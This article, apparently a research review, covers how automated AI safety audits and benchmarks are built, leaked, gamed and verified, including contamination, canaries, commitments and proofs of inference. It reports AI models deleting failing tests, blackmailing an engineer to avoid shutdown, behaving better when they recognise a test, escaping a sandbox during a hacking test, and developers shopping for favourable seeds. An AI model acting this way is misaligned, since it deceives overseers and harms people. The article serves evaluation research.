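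GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were the auditors, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were the targets. Some auditors received no extra material, and some received a real codebase for inspiration. Others received transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark. The researchers ran 20 conversations for nearly every combination, and three judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where higher scores meant more misbehaviour. The table gives the average scores for two of the behaviours.

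| Auditor | Extra material | Reward hacking: DeepSeek | Reward hacking: Grok | Sycophancy: DeepSeek | Sycophancy: Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | None | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | Codebase | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Transcripts | 4.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 3.9 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | Codebase | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | Transcripts | 7.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 2.4 |

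When GPT-5.6 audited Grok 4.5, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 without extra material to 6.1 with the transcripts. The score rose in the other three pairings too. To test whether the auditors were using the transcripts to find weaknesses in the target's past behaviour, Slater and colleagues gave them only the benchmark's abstract, and this produced most of the same rise. The abstract describes agents that delete failing tests, and explains how to set an impossible task by making the tests contradict the instructions. It probably gave the auditors a better idea of what to try.

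The effect also depended on the wording of the seed instructions. When the researchers repeated the reward-hacking test with five seed instructions from an earlier Anthropic study, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. A library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairings. A codebase may limit the auditor to less effective scenarios, or a realistic project may make the target less likely to cheat. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

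The researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the panel of three because it refused to judge too many conversations. In the harmful-compliance audits, requests to GPT-5.6 were refused as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had the codebase. An outsider who tries to repeat a safety test may encounter similar refusals even if the original evaluator is still available.

### Which published claims hold up?

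Slater and colleagues stress how much the measured rates depend on the set-up, but in their averages the order of the two targets was fairly stable for each behaviour. Grok 4.5 scored higher than DeepSeek for reward hacking in five of the six set-ups, though sometimes only slightly, and DeepSeek scored higher for sycophancy in five of six. DeepSeek was also worse for harmful compliance in all three usable set-ups. The gaps in the two exceptions were small enough to be due to chance.

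The size of the gap was much less stable. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score and raised Grok's, so DeepSeek went from more than two points above Grok to about one point below. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the reversed order might be. With only two targets, the experiment also can't show how stable a longer ranking would be.

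Fixed questions can produce the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without software that organises a model's work. One such program splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, and often drops the multiple-choice options. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Two teams using identical questions, one with this program and one without, could therefore disagree by more than 35 points about the difference between these models.

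Relative findings therefore hold up better than rates, mainly when the gap is large and the same auditor tests both models. For example, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that recent models cooperate with misuse much less often than earlier generations. Anthropic gave every target the same 181 seed instructions and used two auditors and three judges from different companies. Bloom's finding that Sonnet 4.5 was the least self-preferring of four Claude models also has reasonable support, because it held in nearly every setting.

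Small differences need more caution, even when they are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that forecast filtering outperformed keeping a random half of the data by only about 0.1 points on Petri's ten-point scale, with GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, changing what the auditor read moved the gap between two models by several points, so a different auditor could easily erase an advantage that small.

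The evidence does little to support claims about how often a model misbehaves in general. Anthropic says that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because the absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seed instructions that could bring out each behaviour. Improving the test can also lower a score. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging by the transcripts, some of them appear to have missed the opportunities, which now came later and among more mundane material.

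An elicitation rate of 12% in Bloom applies only to the model, seed configuration and evaluator used in that test. It can't show that the model would misbehave in 12% of real conversations, or that the model meets a safety limit of 15% set with a different test.

A low score is especially weak evidence that a behaviour is rare. Without extra material, GPT-5.6 found almost no reward hacking in Grok 4.5, and a developer could have published the score of 1.7 as a good result. An outsider with the same auditor, target and judges could have found far more by adding one paragraph to the auditor's instructions. A developer who reports that a model rarely misbehaves should therefore publish everything the auditor received and show that the same auditor can find the behaviour in a model known to have it.

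## What happens when generated items are published

Publishing everything the auditor received makes a result easier to check, but it also makes the test available to anyone collecting training data. If the developer who reported misbehaviour in 12% of 100 scenarios releases all 100 with their transcripts, later models could score better than their behaviour warrants, for three reasons.

An item leak occurs when the test scenarios enter a model's training data. Fresh items solve this problem, but they don't prevent generator leaks or test recognition. A generator leak occurs when a company trains a model on other output from the same generator, or on close imitations, so the model has practised on very similar cases without seeing the test itself. Test recognition occurs when a model learns what a test looks like and behaves better when it recognises one.

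| Problem | What the model has learned | Do new items from the same generator help? | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item leak | The particular scenarios | Yes | Compare published items with unpublished ones from the same run |
| Generator leak | The kind of scenario the generator writes | No | Test the model with a different generator |
| Test recognition | The signs that a conversation is a test | Not if they show the same signs | Read the model's reasoning, or make the scenarios more realistic |

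### Item leaks in published benchmarks

The best measurements of leaked test items come from fixed tests of coding and knowledge. OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from public software projects. The first was faulty scoring. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that required a feature not mentioned in the task description.

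The second reason was that models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI did not estimate how much the exposure raised any model's score.

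OpenAI recommended a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken too. Auditors can find such faults only by reading the tasks, which is a good argument for publishing items even if some leak.

Some models can recite large parts of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models that have not yet had chat training) a few solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing after they answered. It counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and reproduced a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

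The researchers then marked every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. This penalty is too harsh to estimate ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of the others. The difference is six points, but the penalty lowered ERNIE's score there by 74. The effect of having seen a problem could be larger than six points, since ERNIE may also have seen problems it didn't recite.

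Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found little evidence that contamination changes model rankings. They compared 47 public models' answers to the original questions in four benchmarks with their answers to paraphrases of those questions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation that gave half the models an unfair advantage, the ranking didn't change much until the advantage reached about 16 points.

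These results are compatible. Xiao and Cheng's data come from older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which seem to have benefited about equally from leaks. ERNIE and DeepSeek differ greatly in how much of HumanEval they can recite, and a difference like that can change a ranking. A leak that helps every model equally doesn't change the ranking, but it still makes every model's measured failure rate too low.

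None of these benchmarks tests safety. A safety scenario usually has no single correct answer to recite, so a leak would more likely show up as unusually good behaviour on the published scenarios.

### An experiment that encourages a leak

*PARAMETR-Bench*, released in 2026, is designed to measure an item leak by making one as likely as possible. It tests how well AI agents analyse scientific data. In one task, the agent uses simulated observations of galaxies to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. A program generates the data and the correct answers from a random seed.

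The developer published the data, instructions and answers for four seeds on each of four tasks, and withheld an equivalent set made from four other seeds. Each set has 16 test cases, and the two are equally hard apart from chance differences. If a future model has trained on the published files, it should score higher on the published set than on the withheld one. The developer ran four models on both sets in May 2026 as a baseline and planned to return to the experiment after about a year. No result from a later model had appeared by early December 2026.

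The experiment could detect only a large leak. Each set produces about 1,900 yes-or-no marks per model, which would be enough to detect a gap of four or five points if the marks were independent. But an early mistake in an analysis can spoil many later steps, so it is safer to treat each set as 16 results. As in the earlier sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detection requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). If s is the standard deviation between cases of the same task, then

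smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × s × √(2/16) ≈ s.

If a model's score on a task typically varies by 20 points from seed to seed, the experiment can detect a gap of about 20 points, which is roughly the effect of deliberate cheating. In the data that Xiao and Cheng analysed, models fine-tuned on leaked test questions gained an average of 19 points on the original wording. For the public models, 95% of the estimated gains were below 3.5 points, and detecting a gap that small would take about 500 cases per set. The baseline could help somewhat, because if the same seeds are hard for all models, the developer can subtract that difference.

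If a later model shows no gap, the reason won't be clear. The design may resist leaks, or the published files may never have entered the training data. The withheld set could also leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testing a hosted model means sending every prompt to its provider, which may store it. In this experiment the judges were hosted models too, so their providers also received the correct answers. If those records ended up in training data, both sets would leak and the gap would shrink or disappear.

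The same design would work for a safety test. A developer could generate 1,000 scenarios in one run, publish a random half and withhold the rest. If a later model failed 12% of the withheld scenarios but only 7% of the published ones, a likely explanation would be that it had trained on the published ones. With 500 independent scenarios in each half, the chance of detecting a real gap of that size is a little under 80%. The developer should keep all the variations on one idea in the same half. Otherwise a model that had trained on a published scenario would also do better on its near-copy in the withheld half, which would hide part of the leak's effect.

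### Practice on similar items

The PARAMETR-Bench experiment cannot detect a generator leak. The benchmark's generator is public, so a company could train a model on thousands of tasks made with it, and the model would improve equally on both sets. Xiao and Cheng's method has the same limitation. Two of their models had trained on a benchmark's official practice questions, which resemble the test questions, and did equally well on the original test questions and the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng consider this training legitimate and used these models to check that their method raised no false alarms.

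Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the remedies that fail to stop them. They argue that a secret test set prevents only leaks of the items themselves, and that a new item built on a familiar template may still be too easy. They also list regeneration from a published generator as a remedy for familiar templates. But publishing a generator makes it easier to train a model on its output, and regeneration won't work for a model trained this way because the new items will follow the same pattern as its training data.

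Their other, more useful suggestion is that the evaluator decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect the result, such as new names or irrelevant details, and report the score with and without them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a comparison of this kind, using 89 coding tasks in which another team had altered the requirements or the starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones. Overfitting to the familiar tasks could explain the drop, though some of the altered tasks may just be harder.

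*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about safety tests. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model could serve its goals by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in them.

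Training on about 10,000 examples reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three of these tests from 22% to 15%. Adding the assistant's explanation of its ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%. Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so anyone who looked only at the original tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was almost gone.

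Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and wanted advice. This worked as well on the original tests with 3 million tokens of data, compared with 85 million for the largest set of similar scenarios, and it produced the best overall result on the audits. An improved score is therefore not suspicious in itself, but the improvement should carry over to a test with different scenarios. Checking this is a good reason to commission an independent rebuild.

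The experiments used only Anthropic's models and an older version of its audits. The training scenarios came from a new generator that imitated hand-built tests. A company that trained on output from a test's own generator would probably fit that test at least as closely as a company that trained on imitations.

Bloom's self-preservation suites used a blackmail transcript from the 2025 tests as their example. Two of the 16 target models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios. A low self-preservation score for either could partly reflect that training, and generating another suite from the same example wouldn't show whether it does. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails in the original test, but it misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

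### Models that recognise a test

Bloom's judge scored misbehaviour and checked for signs that the target recognised it was being tested. Gupta and colleagues counted only the target's unprompted remarks about being tested, which were usually in its written reasoning. Of the 16 models, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 made such remarks repeatedly.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that write no reasoning have fewer chances to reveal that they have done so, and the delusional-sycophancy suites did not allow the target models to write any. The true rate of recognition could therefore be higher than measured, including among the other 12 models.

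A model may look safer than it is if it recognises a test. When researchers testing Sonnet 4.5 for self-preference removed conversations that the judge considered unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as a test, the elicitation rate rose slightly. This fits the idea that models behave better when they know they are being tested, but a badly written scenario could also both make the model suspicious and fail to elicit misbehaviour.

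How much publishing transcripts adds to the problem is unknown. Gupta and colleagues warned about this but did not test it. Even a model that has never seen the generator's output may become suspicious if a scenario is implausible.

Anthropic tried to remove such giveaways from Petri. It added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and returns a message for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. It also rewrote the seed instructions, adding specific names, places and background and removing language that implied nobody was watching. Together, the changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37.2% and the new instructions alone by 21.7%.

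About half the problem therefore remained, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about whether models recognize tests without saying so. Some of the features that give a test away are also essential to it. For example, a scenario about the misuse of authority has to give the model unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious. Running the old seed instructions again would have produced new conversations with many of the same faults, so Anthropic had to change the generator.

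An agent with web access can also find a published test while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates search results that reveal only a benchmark's name or question numbers from those that reveal a question's context or answer. In a safety test, the name alone could make the result unreliable, because the agent could infer from it that the situation isn't real. Bloom avoids this problem because its simulated tools never reach the real web, but tests that use live search are still exposed to it.

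### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code that a benchmark's maker puts in every published file. The maker asks AI companies to remove any document containing the code from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for test files. If companies comply, a marker in the transcripts also prevents models from learning the generator's recurring patterns or the general look of a test from those files.

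The system relies on cooperation and on the marker staying with the text. Someone who quotes a scenario in a blog post will probably leave the marker out, and a translation may omit it too. A marker in the archive also has no effect on a company that runs the generator to make its own training data.

A checker can also use a marker to look for a leak. tianpan.co's *The benchmark leak* (2026) describes comparing the probability that a model assigns to the marker with the probabilities it assigns to random codes of the same length. If the model had never seen the marker, there would be only a one in 1,000 chance that it would assign the marker a higher probability than all of 999 random codes. The checker needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

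If a model can reproduce the marker, it trained on some text containing it, but that text could be an article about the benchmark. Failure to reproduce the marker is even weaker evidence, because a company could delete the marker and keep the items. In an experiment like PARAMETR-Bench's, though, a marker in the published files would help explain why a model does no better on the published set. If the model can reproduce the marker, it has probably seen the files without benefiting much from them.

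In a conversational test, the marker belongs in the stored files, not in the messages sent to the target, where it would reveal that the conversation is a test.

### Ways to release an archive

Developers have several options between publishing the whole item archive and keeping all of it secret.

| Release | What a checker can do | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| In full, immediately | Rescore every transcript, look for faulty scenarios and attempt an exact rerun | Everything, to everyone |
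| In full, after a delay | The same, if the models are still available | Everything, but only after the suite has served its purpose |
| Encrypted, with the password published | The same as for immediate release | Little to automatic collection, everything to anyone who uses the password |
| Random sample | Estimate how many scenarios are faulty and how often the judge is wrong | The sampled items and the generator's style |
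| Vetted researchers only | Everything, though other readers have to trust their report | Everything, to a small group |

Delaying publication protects the current suite but may prevent an exact rerun. If a Bloom archive had been published after a year, researchers could have rescored it, but they couldn't have rerun the benchmark on Anthropic's own service with the original auditor, Opus 4.1, because Anthropic would already have retired that model.

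Publishing the items in a password-protected file, along with the password, keeps readable text away from programs that copy web pages in bulk and adds almost no work for the checker. It won't stop a company that wants the items, or an agent that can find the password and open the file during a test. If the developer withholds the password, outsiders can't read the items, but a cryptographic commitment can still prove later that the file has not changed.

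Readers can learn a lot about a suite's quality from a random sample. If ten of the 100 scenarios have system prompts that practically order the misbehaviour, a random 30 will include at least one of them about 98% of the time. But the same sample will contain, on average, fewer than four of the 12 conversations that the judge flagged, too few to correct the 12% figure. A developer could instead release all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the developer did not hand-pick that sample, because hand-picked examples are much less useful. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test with a private test set, releases only illustrative examples that are not part of the live test. These show readers what the items look like but can't be used to check a score.

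Vetted researchers can examine everything without making it public, but if the target model is hosted, its provider still receives every prompt. The test's developer therefore also needs a promise that the provider will not train on the prompts. The archive may also need protection from the target model itself. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability and broke into outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

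Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep a test's content private and publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They count the scoring rule as content, but makers of generated safety tests should publish it. Readers can't interpret a rate of 12%, for example, without knowing that it counts scores of 7 or more.

There is also less reason to keep test items secret once a developer replaces a suite. The old items no longer affect new scores, and if the generator is public, anyone can produce thousands more like them. Releasing the old archive with a marker and a published password would then allow rescoring with little extra risk. The main exceptions are anchor items, which later versions of the test reuse, and dangerous material.

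### Items too dangerous to publish

In a safety test, the target's answers are often more dangerous than the items. Readers learn very little from a request for help making a nerve agent, but a transcript in which a model gives correct instructions could help someone make one. According to Anthropic, earlier generations of models often responded to Petri's auditors with material that could help people make harmful drugs or plan terrorist attacks. A checker needs to read such answers to decide whether the judge was right to flag a conversation.

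Sometimes the items are dangerous too. A suite like the one Zhang and colleagues built from their most successful prompts is also a collection of working attacks. Those attacks may become less useful as companies improve their models, so delaying publication can reduce the risk. Delay helps much less with instructions for making a weapon, which may work just as well in ten years.

A developer can publish the harmless parts of such an archive, with the scores and the judge's instructions, and let vetted specialists read the rest. Removing only the dangerous passages is better than removing whole conversations, because readers can still see how the auditor behaved and what it asked the target to do. The developer should report how many conversations it removed and how the judge scored them. If it withholds only the 12 flagged transcripts, outsiders can check the 88 passes for missed failures,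 but they can't tell whether any of the reported failures were real.

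## Proving something about a test without publishing it

A developer who keeps the item archive secret can still prove some facts about it. It is worth proving that the published score came from the only run, because a developer who runs a test many times can choose which result to report.

Suppose a template generator builds suites of 100 items and the model's true failure rate is 20%. A single run has about a one in 40 chance of giving a failure rate of 12% or less. If the developer tries 20 random seeds and reports only the suite with the lowest failure rate, that chance rises to about 40%, and the reported rate averages a little under 13%. With 1,000 items per suite, it would still average about 17.6%. This practice, called seed shopping, is hard to detect afterwards because every item and answer in the chosen suite is genuine. Rescoring will confirm the reported rate, and an exact rerun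 may too.

### Commitments

The main defence is a commitment, a published fingerprint that ties the developer to a file without revealing it. The developer computes the fingerprint with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different fingerprint. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on data markets, requires a commitment to be binding, so that the developer can't later produce a different file that fits it, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the file's contents from it.

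A fingerprint alone doesn't always hide the file. If the secret is a random seed between 1 and 1,000,000, anyone can compute all million fingerprints and find the match. The developer therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, before computing the fingerprint. To open the commitment, the developer reveals both the file and the salt. In *TRUCE* (2024), Rajore, Chandran and colleagues compare this to handing over a locked box and giving the key later.

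Committing to a random seed doesn't prevent seed shopping, because the developer can try 20 seeds first and commit to the best one. The seed has to come from a source that the developer doesn't control, after the developer has fixed everything else.

### A protocol for a secret suite

For a template generator, the whole procedure could run as follows.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the test plan, which includes the generator's code and settings, the source documents, the judge and its instructions, the number of items and the scoring rule.
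2. The developer fixes the target by publishing a fingerprint of its weights or, for another company's hosted model, its dated version name.
3. The developer names a future public source of randomness, such as next Saturday's national lottery draw, and commits to a list of secret numbers, one for each item.
4. After the draw, the developer combines each secret number with the lottery result to get the random seed for that item.
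5. The developer runs the generator, the target and the judge once.
6. The developer publishes a single fingerprint covering all the transcripts, together with the list of scores.
7. A second lottery draw selects the transcripts that the developer must open.

The secret numbers are necessary because the template generator is open. If the lottery result alone determined the seeds, anyone could run the generator and read the whole suite. Combining the lottery result with the secret numbers prevents outsiders from computing the seeds and the developer from choosing them. When the developer retires the suite, it can reveal the secret numbers so that anyone can regenerate every item.

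A dishonest developer could still register 20 test plans and publish only one result, or blame a bad run on a technical fault and start again. Readers therefore need a public register of all the plans, and they should be suspicious of any plan that never led to a result.

The single fingerprint in step 6 comes from a hash tree. With eight transcripts, the developer fingerprints each one, then fingerprints the results in pairs to get four, then two, then one, called the root. To open the third transcript, the developer reveals it along with three fingerprints, one each for the fourth transcript, the first pair and the last four. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. With 1,000 transcripts, opening one takes only ten extra fingerprints. Readers can recompute the failure rate from the list of scores, which reveals little about the items.

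### What opening a sample can catch

If the developer has tampered with 5% of the transcripts in a large archive, the chance that 60 chosen at random are all sound is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so opening 60 detects the tampering about 95% of the time. To turn a true score of 20% into 12%, the developer would have to alter 8% of the transcripts, and opening 60 would detect that more than 99% of the time. Tampering with 1% would go undetected more than half the time, but it could change the score by only one percentage point.

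Rajore and colleagues use the same calculation to check the quality of a secret dataset. The owner commits to every item, and an auditor then picks 100 at random to inspect. If more than 5% of the dataset is bad, the chance that all 100 items pass is at most about 0.6%.

The sample must be drawn after the developer publishes the root. If the root determined the sample, the developer could change one salt, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat until the sample missed the altered transcripts. With a 4.6% chance of success each time, this would take about 22 attempts on average, which is very little work for a computer.

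These figures assume that the checker recognises tampering on sight. Tampering with the items is easy to detect, because the checker can run the generator with the opened secret number and see whether the same item appears. The checker can also grade the transcript again with the judge named in the plan, although a language-model judge may give a slightly different score. The target's reply is much harder to check. If the developer has replaced a harmful answer with an invented refusal, the transcript will look normal. Running the target again helps only a little, since models sometimes give different answers between runs. Proving that the reply is genuine requires either special hardware or a proof of the model's computation.

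### Hiding the test and the model from each other

*TRUCE* is an early attempt to let a dataset owner and a model owner run a test together when the first wants to hide the test items, so that nobody can train on them, and the second wants to hide the model's weights. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built a platform that supports five arrangements and timed three of them on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

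| Arrangement | Who else sees the items | Who else sees the weights | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset owner sends items to a hosted model | The model owner | Nobody | Not timed |
| The dataset owner runs an open-weight model | Nobody | Everybody | Not timed |
| A trusted third party runs the test | The third party | The third party | 0.053 |
| Secure hardware runs the test | Nobody | Nobody | 0.054 |
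| Both owners compute jointly on encrypted data | Nobody | Nobody | 12.3 |

Secure multiparty computation, in which the two sides compute jointly on encrypted data, was more than 200 times slower than using the third party and required them to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes to process 5,153 items. Its most efficient versions assume that both sides run the agreed code, so they protect against a participant who tries to see the other's data, but not against a developer who fakes a score by running different code.

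Rajore and colleagues also point out that a dataset owner could show an auditor a good dataset and then test the model on a poor one. To prevent this, the auditor and the model owner should receive the same commitment, and the test should include a check that the dataset matches it. Secure hardware can make this check when it loads the file, but joint computation needs a separate proof.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

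A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to benchmark scores. In this system, the test inputs are public and only the weights are secret. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and proves that a model with this fingerprint produces the claimed outputs from these inputs. The checker can verify the proof without the weights or a powerful computer.

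The developer can publish the outputs and let readers calculate the score. To hide the outputs too, the developer needs a further proof that the score was calculated correctly. The same method could hide the test items behind a fingerprint, but South and colleagues warn that scores on an unknown test mean little by themselves. They suggest comparing two models on the same hidden test, or proving particular facts about the test separately.

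Their system was far too slow for a language model of practical size. The largest language model they tested had only 250,000 parameters, and each token it generated needed its own proof, which took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) to produce. Checking a proof took under three seconds, which is convenient for outside checkers, but a developer would have to produce thousands of proofs for a single test suite.

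### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can prove facts about a test with less computation, if readers trust its manufacturer. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety-testing procedure designed around this feature.

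The model provider and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall result. An attestation ties this result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the dataset, and is recorded in a public log. Later, a customer can send a prompt to an enclave running the model and receive a reply with an attestation that links the reply to the logged audit. Each session starts with empty memory, so one user's prompts can't leak into another's session.

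Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, after compressing the model to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), which made the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would take about 15 hours to process that many tokens.

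Most of this overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary computer, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Rajore and colleagues had found that a GPU was only 1% slower in secure mode. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production system with secure GPUs to have an overhead of about five times, though at the time a single secure test could not use several GPUs, which limited the size of the model.

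Compression creates another difficulty, because the enclave may test a slightly different model from the one customers use. The enclave can prove that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. Their failure rates on the toxicity test were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6% respectively.

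Researchers have broken several kinds of secure hardware by manipulating memory or observing side effects of the computation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can decide which attestation to trust. But each additional system is another place from which the weights or items could leak. An enclave alone also doesn't prevent seed shopping, because a developer could run 20 enclaves and publish one result unless the public log also records every start.

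### Proofs for large models

Cryptographic proofs, which don't require trust in a hardware manufacturer, have improved greatly since 2024. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A single H100 GPU processed about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. The overhead per GPU was still 72 to 94 times that of ordinary use.

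FlashProve hides the weights, so it could suit a company that keeps its models private. Its main weakness for safety tests is that it checks so little of a reply. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, each proof by default covers only one token and assumes that the model always picks the most likely token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. A reply that someone has cut short also passes as complete, which could matter if the harmful part came at the end.

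Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which come from a seed the provider didn't choose. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that rate, a developer could prove 100 such replies in about two and a half hours for $6.40. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them. Sable is therefore practical mainly for open-weight models.

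Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number calculations, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A safety score could change too, since one different word near the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance. The score would strictly apply only to the whole-number version, so the proof would cover customers only if they used that version.

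Other researchers avoid this problem by checking only samples of the original computation. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate results in a hash tree, then opens a small part of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system that proves the whole computation took 388 seconds for Llama 2 7B. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) extends spot checks to closed models as companies normally run them. Song assumes that a dishonest provider will abandon and retry proofs until the sample looks good, and takes enough samples to withstand up to 2⁶⁴ attempts.

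Song's design is meant to catch providers that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. At the default settings, it accepts a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong or just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. This would be far too lenient for a safety test, where replacing one sentence could turn a failure into a pass. Lowering both limits to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and more than six times the work, and short substitutions could still go undetected.

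### Valid proofs of bad tests

Even a perfect proof does not show that the items are good. South and colleagues make this point about their own method, writing that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a developer could honestly prove a failure rate of 12% even if loaded system prompts caused most of the failures. Someone has to read the items to discover this, so opening a random sample remains useful even when a proof covers the whole run.

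A proof also does not show that the judge is right. In the SSP-Bench experiments, two judges gave very different failure rates for the same responses. In such a case, a developer could prove either rate by committing in advance to the judge that produced it. The commitment prevents the developer from switching judges after seeing the results, but readers still need human labels or a second judge to decide which rate is more accurate.

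A proof about a test also covers only the model with the published fingerprint, which may not be the one that customers use. South and colleagues let a customer challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. Each proof covers only that answer, but random challenges would make it risky for the provider to routinely substitute another model. Schnabl and colleagues instead attach an attestation to every reply. The same weights can behave differently with a new system prompt, so Song's commitment includes the provider's hidden instructions as well as the weights.

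### When a language model writes the items

The lottery protocol doesn't work for most language-model generators, because a checker can't recompute their scenarios from a seed. The developer has to record the scenarios as they appear and commit to the record. But the developer could generate 20 suites, test the model on all of them and commit only to the one with the best result, and the public draw wouldn't prevent this.

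Generating a large pool of scenarios first makes this much less effective. The developer could write 2,000 scenarios, publish the root of their hash tree and use the lottery to pick 100 of them. If the scenarios are independent and the true failure rate is 20%, choosing the best of 20 such pools would lower the expected score only to about 18.3%, and the developer would have to run 40,000 conversations to find that pool. The developer could still fill the pool with easy scenarios by hand. A checker could look for this by running the same generator and comparing the new scenarios with the opened ones.

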